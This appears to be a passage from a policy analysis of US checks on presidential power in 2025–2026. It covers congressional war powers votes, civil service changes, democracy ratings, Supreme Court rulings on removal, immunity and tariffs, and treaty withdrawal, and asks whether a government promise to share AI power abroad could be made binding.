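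The Senate failed nine times to pass a measure against the Iran war. On 23 June, on the tenth attempt, it voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had passed earlier that month. Four Republicans voted in favour and two were absent, as Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. It was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution to end a war under the 1973 war powers law.

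The vote had little legal force. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure must go to the president for signature or veto to have legal effect. White House officials called the 1973 law unconstitutional and said hostilities had already ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, 38 days into the war and within the 60-day limit. Scott Anderson, a legal scholar at the Brookings Institution, told Zengerle that the executive would probably ignore the resolution and that it was unclear who could sue to enforce it.

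Congress can avoid the problem of 1983 by passing a joint resolution, which goes to the president, but he can veto it. In 2019 Trump vetoed a measure that would have ended American support for the Saudi war in Yemen, according to *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026), an article on an anti-war news site. Either way, a simple majority cannot stop a war that the president wants to continue.

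The June vote may still have made it politically harder to resume the war, but not by enough to keep the fighting from escalating by late July. Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reports that the House narrowly voted against the war a second time and the Senate defeated a similar measure. Congress had more control over the war's funding. In June the administration was preparing to ask for tens of billions of dollars to pay for a conflict that, in the words of ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026), it had "launched on its own".

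Congress took almost four months to produce a majority against an unpopular war that everyone could see. If a president used a decisive AI lead against another country, the outcome might be settled sooner, and legislators might see far less of what was happening. An AI system already built and running would also need less new money than a war, so Congress would be too late to stop it by refusing funds.

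### Oversight and the civil service

Republican-led committees could demand documents and testimony in 2025 and 2026, but seldom used that power against the administration. Gooding (2026) reports in *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* that Republican members sometimes missed hearings on immigration enforcement. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

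Nord and colleagues also criticise the Senate for confirming loyalists who lacked relevant qualifications. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from a law article that is sharply critical of the president, and because senators normally approve most nominees from their own party. The dismissals are easier to establish because anyone can count them.

Inspectors general are auditors inside government departments who look for waste, fraud and illegality. Early in his term, Trump dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. He also dismissed the Senate-confirmed head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects officials who report wrongdoing. Nord and colleagues describe further removals of senior people at the FBI and at the departments of Defense, Justice, State and Homeland Security. These officials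 rarely stop a president themselves, but Congress and the courts rely on what they uncover.

More than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025, after mass layoffs and offers of voluntary departure. The figure includes people who would have retired or resigned anyway, so it overstates how many the administration pushed out. Some offices lost most of their staff. About 70 percent of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division left after the administration changed the division's priorities.

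Officials who remain may have less protection. Most career officials can appeal to an independent board if their agency dismisses them. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the civil service, issued a rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career officials whose work influences policy. Officials in this category cannot appeal their dismissal to the board. The office expected the rule to affect about 50,000 posts, roughly 2 percent of the federal workforce.

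The administration defends the rule by arguing that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who obstruct it should not be almost impossible to dismiss. The rule forbids agencies to demand personal loyalty to the president, but an official who suspects they were dismissed for lacking it will have no independent board to appeal to. The rule covers a small part of the civil service, but that part matters most to AI commitments, because an order to cut off another country's access to American AI systems would pass through policy officials, who would decide whether to object.

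### Are the experts too gloomy?

Some political scientists doubt that expert ratings can show whether democracy is declining. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at countable outcomes, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the difference is that experts had become stricter after years of news about democracy in danger, and scored the same conduct lower than they once would have.

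Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied in the same journal that countable facts are also biased and leave out much of what matters. For example, a government can take over a court without losing or cancelling an election. They also looked for growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts and found little sign of it.

Little and Meng studied the world average before Trump's second term, so their results do not show whether the United States declined in 2025. But their worry about expert bias is especially relevant there, since American academics lean strongly towards the Democrats. If dislike of the president drove the ratings, the scores should have fallen across the board, but the declines were uneven. Freedom of association, which the experts did reassess, slipped only from 0.94 to 0.91, and judicial constraints fell by 0.06 while legislative constraints fell by 0.25.

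Simple partisanship also explains earlier years poorly. The Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that the index was 0.85 in 2008, under a Republican president, and fell from 0.79 to 0.75 in 2024, under a Democratic one.

Other ratings also fell, but by very different amounts. Between 2024 and 2025, Freedom House's US score fell from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. On a 100-point scale, these are drops of 3 and 2 points, compared with 18 for V-Dem. The rating from Bright Line Watch, an academic group that regularly surveys American political scientists, fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between the November 2024 election and February 2025. All four ratings depend on judgement, so their agreement does not answer Little and Meng's objection. The gaps between them are a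 reason not to rely on V-Dem's exact number or its comparison with 1965.

The cancelled funds, the war begun without a vote and the vacant inspector general posts are more reliable evidence here because they do not depend on anybody's rating. They support V-Dem's finding that constraints on the president weakened, but they cannot show whether the right figure is 0.61 or 0.70.

### How much was one-party control?

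A Congress controlled by the president's own party usually investigates the administration less. Some of the decline in investigations in 2025 may therefore be an ordinary result of the 2024 election and may reverse when the majority changes.

Pew's figures allow a rough test, because party control has changed several times since 2005.

| Change in Congress | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
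| Democrats take both chambers from President Bush's party, January 2007 | 0.80 (2006) | 0.84 (2007) |
| Republicans hold both chambers as Trump first takes office, January 2017 | 0.83 (2016) | 0.75 (2017) |
| Democrats take the House from Trump's party, January 2019 | 0.74 (2018) | 0.74 (2019) |
| Republicans hold both chambers as Trump returns, January 2025 | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) |

The closest case to the present one is 2007, when the index rose by 0.04, about what the formula predicts if legislative constraints recover fully from their 2025 level. In 2019, when the opposition won only the House, the index did not move. One-party control does not always bring a low score, since the index rose slightly in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. With so few cases, and so much else changing at the same time, the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests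 that a change of majority adds a few hundredths to the index, compared with the 0.18 that the country lost in 2025.

Congress had also begun to resist before the election, while Republicans still controlled it. Until the middle of 2026, Trump had almost unanimous support from Republican legislators. Then four Republican senators voted against the war. Others objected to a $1.8 billion fund to compensate political allies who Trump said federal authorities had targeted, and they held up a $70 billion bill for immigration enforcement. Congress still had these powers, and members used them once the president became unpopular and their own seats were at risk. Congress may do nothing while a president is popular, so it is a less dependable check than its formal powers imply.

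The president's party lost badly in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reported that they would hold at least 51 of the 100 Senate seats. Two days later, *The End of an Era* (2026), a post on an election-tracking blog, put the number at 54, with two races undecided.

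This is strong evidence that American elections could still remove a governing majority, and it is the kind of fact Little and Meng would count. Before the election, Nord and colleagues had warned of threats to the vote, including an executive order on election rules and lawsuits against 24 states that refused to hand over voter records. The blog's author, a critic of Trump, thinks Trump did not contest the result because the margin was too wide to overturn. If so, we cannot infer from the election what would have happened after a narrow defeat.

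It also does little to reverse the losses inside the executive branch. The president still decides whom to nominate as inspector general. Departed specialists may not return, and their replacements will need years to learn the work. Future presidents of either party can cite the pocket rescissions of 2025 and 2026 as precedents. V-Dem's scores will be slow to show which losses last. The 2026 scores will include new ratings of elections but won't reflect the new Congress, because they describe each country as of 31 December.

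### What the new majority can do

From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Likely subjects include the Iran war and the president's business interests, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026). Senate control also lets Democrats block nominees, as Elliott notes in *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump* (2026). Because the government needs new appropriations every year, either chamber can refuse to fund a policy it opposes.

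The administration has already signalled that it will resist House oversight. On 9 November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House oversight committee. Scharf accepted that Congress may investigate "within settled constitutional limits", but said the administration would not give in to what he called unlawful process. Garcia replied that Congress gets its authority from the Constitution and does not need the White House's permission (Skinner 2026, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*).

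If an official defies a House subpoena, the House can ask for a criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring it. The House can sue instead, but this takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay would last the new Congress's entire two-year term.

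Passing laws is even harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The table uses the November counts of 258 House seats and 54 Senate seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Where the Democrats stand |
|---|---|---|
| Issue subpoenas | Majority of a committee, or its chair under many committees' rules | Enough |
| Reject a nominee | Majority of the Senate | Enough |
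| Refuse to fund a policy | Majority of either chamber | Enough |
| Impeach an official | Majority of the House | Enough |
| Remove an impeached official | 67 senators | 13 short |
| Pass an ordinary law | Majority of the House, 60 senators and the president's signature | 6 senators short, and facing a veto |
| Override a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 32 representatives and 13 senators short |

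Democrats can refuse, expose or delay, but repairing the checks would usually take a new law, such as one that bans pocket rescissions or restores the right of appeal to officials who have lost it. Their best opportunity is probably the yearly spending bills, because a president who vetoes one risks shutting down part of the government. Freking notes that Democrats were already trying to write stricter language against impoundment into the next set of bills.

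The same limits apply to a promise to share AI power. The new Congress could refuse to pay for a programme aimed at dominating other countries, and it could question the officials who run it. But a law requiring the government to share computing capacity abroad would need either the signature of the president it was meant to bind or the votes of 32 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate to override a veto.

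## What have the courts decided about presidential power, and who thinks they are right?

Congress can pass few new laws over this president's objection, so a lot depends on whether judges enforce the laws it has already passed. V-Dem's experts lowered their score for judicial constraints only slightly in 2025, and between December 2025 and June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Trump on troops, tariffs, citizenship and the central bank. But the Court also gave him control of most of the agencies that Congress had made independent of the president. A promise to share AI power could depend on a statute or an agency, so its recipients need to know why the Court enforced some of Congress's choices and struck down others.

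### Who may dismiss officials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress created it in 1914, gave its five commissioners fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The lower courts sided with her because the Supreme Court had upheld the same limits on dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

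The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided six to three on 29 June. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to a single president and requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so Congress creates officers to help. Roberts reasoned that these officers use the president's power and have none of their own. If the president could not dismiss them, he argued, they could use that power against the president's wishes, and the executive would no longer have one head. The justices of 1935 had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC executes the law when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court.

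The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The justices left open whether a president can personally dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appoints, and they did not mention any exception for the civil service. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad". If later courts take it literally, more officials may lose their right of appeal, as 50,000 did in 2026.

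Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it expected them to stay independent. Presidents now hold all those powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but not if it also faced a hostile FTC rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for a new securities offence. Congress granted the powers by simple majority but would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to take them back, because a president would veto the attempt.

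On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 a federal housing official accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and within days Trump announced that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

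The Supreme Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), with Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joining the three liberal justices. The majority ruled on narrow grounds, holding that courts may review a president's reasons for dismissing a Federal Reserve governor, and that Congress had entitled Cook to see the evidence and reply to it before any final decision. It did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would justify dismissal. Trump may therefore try again with a proper procedure, although the majority indicated that he would need a serious reason, not just a wish for a more agreeable governor.

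Roberts justified the different treatment with history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and left them mostly under directors who answered to private shareholders. He also described an earlier bank, from the Revolutionary War, in terms close to the theory of credible commitment. The Continental Congress had printed so much money that its currency was almost worthless, and it realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by letting someone else control the money supply.

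An agency set up to carry out a promise to share AI power would limit the government's freedom to act for the same reason, but it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule. The majority's answer depends on the particular history of central banking, so it is unlikely to protect a new AI regulator, however strong the practical case for independence.

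### Suing and prosecuting a president

Two earlier rulings weakened courts' ability to restrain or punish a president. One was *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from Trump's prosecution for trying to overturn the 2020 election. The Court held 6–3 that former presidents have broad immunity from criminal charges. The immunity is absolute for acts within a president's core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons. It is at least presumptive for other official acts, and prosecutors can overcome that presumption only by showing that the charge would not endanger the executive's authority or functions. Private acts have no protection. Roberts argued that a president who feared prosecution would hesitate to act decisively. Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling placed presidents above the law.

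A decision to withhold AI capacity from an ally, or to use AI against a rival, would almost certainly be an official act. Prosecution was one of the penalties that could have deterred a president from ordering such a breach, but it has been a remote threat since the 2024 immunity ruling. The president's subordinates don't have this immunity, but he can pardon them for federal crimes.

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. In January 2025 Trump had ordered officials to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there illegally. Several judges issued injunctions blocking the order nationwide. The Supreme Court held, again by six votes to three, that the judges had probably exceeded their authority. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that a 1789 law gave federal courts only the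 kinds of remedy that English courts of equity traditionally used, and that those remedies protected only the parties to a case.

Suppose the government owes computing capacity to ten foreign companies and two of them sue. A judge can order it to supply those two, but the injunction may not help the other eight. The companies could try to bring a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Opponents of the citizenship order did this, and within two weeks of the ruling in *CASA* a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the order again for a class of children. Broad protection is therefore still possible after *CASA*, but getting it is slower and less certain.

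### Powers that Congress had not granted

The citizenship dispute returned to the Supreme Court, and Trump lost. According to ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026), Roberts's last opinion of the term "effectively slammed the door shut" on redefining citizenship by executive order.

Trump had already lost over his use of the National Guard, the part-time military force that states and the federal government share. He called up Guard troops to support federal immigration agents in Chicago against the wishes of the governor of Illinois, relying on a law that lets a president do so when he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces". In December 2025 the Court refused, with three justices dissenting, to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued. The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the military. Trump would therefore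 first have to show that he could lawfully use soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and the government had not identified any authority for that.

Trump's most expensive defeat in court was over tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency caused by a foreign threat. Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners and up to 145 percent on some from China, as the American Society of International Law recounts. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Court found that a general permission to regulate imports did not transfer that power to the president. Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

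The six justices disagreed about how clearly Congress must grant a power. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists only Gorsuch and Barrett as joining Roberts in a narrower part of the ruling, which applied the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authority from Congress for any extraordinary power it claims. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result.

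On the day of the ruling, Trump replaced part of what he had lost by announcing a new 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. He was already using other trade laws, including Section 301 of the same act, which supported tariffs on many Chinese goods (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The ruling still left him with much less freedom, because Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Another statute was also available in the Chicago case. The Insurrection Act lets presidents use soldiers to enforce the law in some circumstances, though invoking it would have been more drastic.

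A president who loses under one law will look for another, and there are many. The emergency powers act covers exports as well as imports, so a president could declare an emergency and prohibit exports of chips or AI services to a partner country. The tariff ruling would not prevent this.

### More power over his branch, less against Congress?

Sarah Isgur, a legal commentator, told ABC News that the Court was making the president more accountable for his own branch but "less powerful against Congress". Her description fits the tariff case well, but some of the other rulings less well.

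| Ruling | Who won | What Congress had enacted | Does it fit Isgur's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, 2024 | Trump | Criminal laws | No, because some of these laws now bind presidents less |
| Injunctions, 2025 | Trump | A general power for courts to grant remedies | Neither way, because it was the courts that lost power |
| National Guard, 2025 | Illinois | A limited power to call up troops | Yes |
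| Tariffs, 2026 | Importers | A power to regulate imports in emergencies | Yes |
| FTC, 2026 | Trump | Protection from dismissal | Only half, because Congress lost too |
| Federal Reserve, 2026 | Cook | Protection from dismissal | Only half, because the president lost control within his own branch |
| Citizenship, 2026 | Opponents of the order | Citizenship for people born in the country | Yes |

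*Slaughter* is the hardest case for Isgur. The Court struck down a clear rule that Congress had written and presidents of both parties had worked under for decades. The ruling gave the president more power over his own branch by taking power from Congress. The order that let foreign aid lapse in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the president is weaker against Congress. ABC News adds three 6–3 immigration rulings from the same term that widened the administration's discretion. One of them prevents courts from reviewing the administration's reasons for ending the temporary protection of hundreds of thousands of migrants.

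Trump lost in court when he claimed a power over people outside the government that Congress had not given him. He won when Congress had tried to decide which officials would use a power it had given, except in the case of the Federal Reserve. He also won on the question of whether prosecutors could charge him.

These cases do not show how the Court would respond if a president used AI systems against another country. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, the government conceded in the tariff case that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and every justice treated the dispute as one about the meaning of a statute. A president who used AI in this way would probably claim inherent power as commander-in-chief rather than concede that he had none.

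### Does the administration obey?

A favourable judgment does little for a foreign partner if officials ignore it. The administration complied with the Supreme Court's most visible rulings against it. It stopped collecting the emergency tariffs, and Trump announced in late December 2025 that he was withdrawing the National Guard from Chicago.

The administration's record in the lower courts is worse. In July 2025 the Washington Post reviewed 337 lawsuits against the administration and found that judges had ruled against it in 165. In 57 of those, or 35 percent, the administration was accused of defying or frustrating the court. Many of the accusations came from plaintiffs, who have an interest in making them, so this is not a rate of proven disobedience. The accusations range from withholding information to failing to carry out an order. Administration officials deny defying the courts, and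 Trump has said he always abides by rulings and then appeals.

A count by judges is stronger evidence, though it covers only one state and one agency. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of President George W. Bush, published a list of 96 orders in 74 cases that the immigration enforcement agency ICE had violated since the start of that month. His colleagues had compiled the list quickly from their own cases, and he thought it probably understated the problem. Most of the cases concerned people in detention who were seeking release. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, dismissed Schiltz as an activist judge, while government lawyers in Minnesota said the number of cases had overwhelmed them. The list does not show how many orders ICE obeyed, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of violations either.

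Whether a government disobeys a court order out of overload or defiance, the effect is much the same for someone waiting for the order to work. Disobedience seems most likely where the orders are numerous, the facts are hard to check and few people are watching. In a dispute over whether a government had delivered the computing capacity it owed, at least the facts would be hard to check, because the judge would have to rely on the executive for much of the evidence.

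### The case for a unitary executive

*Slaughter* was a victory for unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including the power to dismiss its officials. The theory's opponents believe Congress may shield some officials from presidential direction, a position Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, calls executive pluralism.

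Defenders rely first on the text of Article II. The framers considered a divided executive and rejected it. Most states in the 1780s had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and Alexander Hamilton argued that when several people share executive power, voters cannot tell whom to blame. In 1789, the first Congress debated how a president could remove the heads of the new departments. James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" it. The final laws assumed that the president could remove these officers without the Senate's consent.

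The same defenders say that a unitary executive is more democratic because voters choose the president and can reject his party at the next election, while nobody elects an FTC commissioner. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part 3)* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes a version of this argument from Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a leading defender of the theory. Without central control, Prakash writes, some departments might fight climate change while others opposed any action, and voters would hold the president responsible for all of them. The post responds that one president's appointees are unlikely to disagree so completely.

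Roberts also rejected the proposal by Slaughter's lawyers that courts should accept any reasonable protection from dismissal. He thought it would let Congress take over environmental policy, education and most of the Justice Department, leaving the president in charge of very little. The dissenters have no precise answer to this. They would mainly let Congress and the president decide how far such protections should go, as the two had done for more than a century.

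### The case against

Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, starts from the fact that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, which it entrusts to Congress. The Constitution also lets Congress create offices and pass the laws "necessary and proper" for running the government. Parliament had often restricted the English king's power to dismiss officials, so Sotomayor argues that the majority gave presidents a power the Crown never had. Hamilton also wrote, while urging the states to ratify the Constitution, that the president would need the Senate's consent to "displace" officers as well as to appoint them. Roberts suggested that "displace" may have meant "replace", and noted that Hamilton later described removal as an executive power.

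The sharpest disagreement is over what Congress settled in 1789. Roberts believed that if the Constitution gives the president the removal power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict the pardon power. Sotomayor replied that the House was deciding whether the Senate had to approve removals. No version of the bill stated whether Congress could limit the president's reasons for dismissing someone.

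Both opinions cite Prakash. Roberts quotes a 2023 article by Prakash and Aditya Bamzai for the view that the laws of 1789 implicitly recognised a constitutional power to remove officers. Sotomayor quotes a 2006 article in which Prakash concluded that the 1789 decision "did not endorse" the idea that Congress could not modify that power. The two statements are compatible, because a Congress can recognise a power without deciding whether a later law may limit it. The dissent has the better evidence on this narrow historical question, but Roberts's argument from the need for a single responsible head does not depend on what the first Congress decided.

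Critics also point to the agencies Congress created. In 1790 it set up a commission to manage the national debt, and the five members included the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president cannot dismiss from those offices. Roberts answered that the president could fire most of the members, who were cabinet secretaries, and could have excluded the other two from the commission. From 1887 onwards Congress regularly set up commissions with protection like the FTC's, and presidents signed the laws. Roberts replied that a long practice can still be unconstitutional. He cited the 1983 ruling that left Congress's war powers votes with little legal force, even though Congress had by then given itself such votes in nearly 300 provisions over 50 years.

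Some of the criticism comes from conservatives. Peter Wallison, White House counsel under President Reagan, argues in *A return to the separation of powers* that the Court has given up the separation of powers in favour of a strong presidency.

### Saikrishna Prakash's two positions

Prakash has also spent years warning that presidents have become too powerful. He has published a book on the presidency's "ever-expanding powers" and a 2025 article on presidents who need not fear the criminal law, in which he calls impeachment a "phantom menace". Yet in his February 2026 essay, *Too Unitary*, he maintains that the unitary executive, properly understood, is "scarcely terrifying". After *Slaughter*, he denied that the decision had greatly increased presidential power. He argued that independent agencies were never very independent, because a president could usually appoint a majority of the members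 during his term and get his way. Trump, by contrast, praised the ruling for "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* argues that the two positions conflict in practice. If appointments already give a president enough control, it is unclear why he also needs the power to dismiss officials at will. And if every official must follow the president's reading of the law, the laws Congress passes to restrain him lose much of their effect. A nominee cannot credibly promise the Senate to obey a statute, because the president may later order otherwise.

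Prakash's position is at least consistent, since a president may have the right to direct all his officials without having the right to order them to break the law. But it is unclear who would stop him if he gave such an order. The blog's main example is Richard Nixon, whose aides planned in 1971 to use the government against his political enemies. The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service refused to audit the people on Nixon's list. In Trump's second term, according to the blog, officials who refused to pursue the president's opponents lost their jobs.

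The Nixon case only partly supports the critics. Nixon could have dismissed the Treasury secretary or the head of the tax service at any time, so legal protection does not explain why they refused. They believed that they had their own duty to the law, and Nixon may have expected an outcry if he fired them. Restoring the old protections would therefore not be enough to bring back that kind of resistance. But a Supreme Court ruling that officials merely exercise the president's power makes it harder for them to believe they have a separate duty to the law, and gives a president a justification for dismissing those who act on that belief.

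The accountability argument is also weaker for a promise to share AI power than for ordinary policy. Voters can punish a president's party for inflation or an unpopular war, but they may never learn that a president broke a promise to foreigners, or may not care. Gorsuch, who accepts the theory, wrote that electoral accountability is a good thing but "cannot be the only thing".

### Statute or agency

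A promise to share AI power would fare better in court if Congress wrote its terms into a clear statute than if it left them to an independent agency. The model from the first section gives a rough idea of how much protection is lost when an agency loses its independence. Suppose that the courts and an agency each have an even chance of punishing a breach. At least one of them acts with probability 0.75, and the promise holds if the penalty is more than 1.33 times the gain from the breach. If the president can dismiss the agency's heads and it never acts against him, only the courts can punish a breach, and the penalty must be more than twice the gain.

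Congress can still restrain an agency whose members it cannot protect from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a large majority for any decision, so that the president's party could not act alone. Such rules can block an agency's actions, so they might help enforce a promise of restraint. They are much less useful for enforcing a promise to deliver computing capacity every year, because a president could break it by dismissing a few members and leaving the agency unable to act.

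Independent bodies that investigate and report but don't enforce may have survived. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to enforce. An inspectorate that checked whether the government was keeping its promise and reported to Congress, but gave no orders, would have a reasonable chance of keeping its protection from dismissal. It would depend on the executive for access to data centres and records, so Congress would also have to guarantee that access in law.

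In the tariff and Guard cases, judges only had to order a president to stop doing something he had no authority to do. A promise to share AI's benefits requires him to act, and the foreign aid case suggests that judges may not let the intended recipients sue to force him to. A law making that promise would therefore have to fix the amounts and dates, name someone who can sue to enforce it, and state that emergency export powers do not override it.

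## Can a president abandon an international commitment alone?

About 94 percent of the international agreements that the United States enters are executive agreements, which bypass the Senate's procedure for treaties, according to a court opinion in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026). The figure includes agreements that an earlier statute or treaty authorised as well as those a president makes on his own authority. A promise to share AI power could take several forms, and the form affects how easily a later president could drop it.

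### Four forms of commitment

In US constitutional law, a treaty needs the approval of the president and two-thirds of the senators present. Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary statute, as it usually does for trade deals. A president can make some agreements using only his own constitutional powers. Governments can also make political commitments, which they announce but which do not bind them legally.

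| Form | Example | Who must consent to enter | Who can end it | Would a US court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | UN climate convention, 1992 | President and two-thirds of senators present | In practice the president, though perhaps not if a statute forbids it | Only if the treaty operates as domestic law or Congress has passed a law to carry it out |
| Agreement approved by statute | Trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, 2020 | President and a majority of both chambers | The president claims the power, but only Congress can repeal the statute | It would enforce the statute, if someone has the right to sue |
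| Agreement on the president's sole authority | Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | President | President | Rarely, and mainly in settlements of financial claims |
| Political commitment | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | President or a subordinate | President, without notice | No |

A treaty can bind the United States under international law and still be unenforceable in an American court. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of some fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three.

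The Senate had approved every treaty involved, but Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the treaties requiring the United States to comply with the international court were not domestic law by themselves. Congress would have had to pass a law to carry out the judgment, and a presidential memorandum could not replace that law. Texas executed Medellín that August. The courts would not enforce the country's promise even though the president wanted to keep it, so foreign governments can expect even less help from a treaty when the president wants to break it. A treaty on sharing AI's benefits would also need money, which only Congress can appropriate.

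Approval by statute avoids part of this problem because the statute is already domestic law, but it may still give foreigners no right to sue. The law approving the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada bars everyone except the US government from bringing a claim under the agreement. For agreements made on the president's sole authority, the main exception concerns financial claims. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the deal that freed American hostages in Iran and moved claims against Iran from American courts to an international tribunal.

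Courts cannot enforce a political commitment. In February 2025 the United States arranged to pay El Salvador $6 million to imprison 300 alleged gang members for a year. Five non-profit groups sued to have the arrangement declared unlawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. Department of State*, the judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the arrangement had no legal force of its own. Cancelling it would probably have changed nothing, since the government's authority to transfer the prisoners came from other laws. A country relying on an American political commitment would want a court to enforce it rather than cancel it, but that suit would also fail because the commitment has no legal force.

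### Leaving a treaty

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. When President Carter ended the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but a majority did not agree on why. Four justices thought it was a political question, which judges should leave to the other branches. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed the president.

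President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the same way, and a district court dismissed a congressman's challenge in 2002 (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Trump took the United States out of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights over other members' territory, in 2020. The Supreme Court has never held that presidents have the power to withdraw from treaties alone, but they have it in practice because neither the courts nor Congress has stopped them.

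Most legal scholars accept unilateral withdrawal, within limits. According to the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary of American law, a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty unilaterally if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress has restricted it. The second condition matters for AI because it leaves Congress room to limit an exit in advance.

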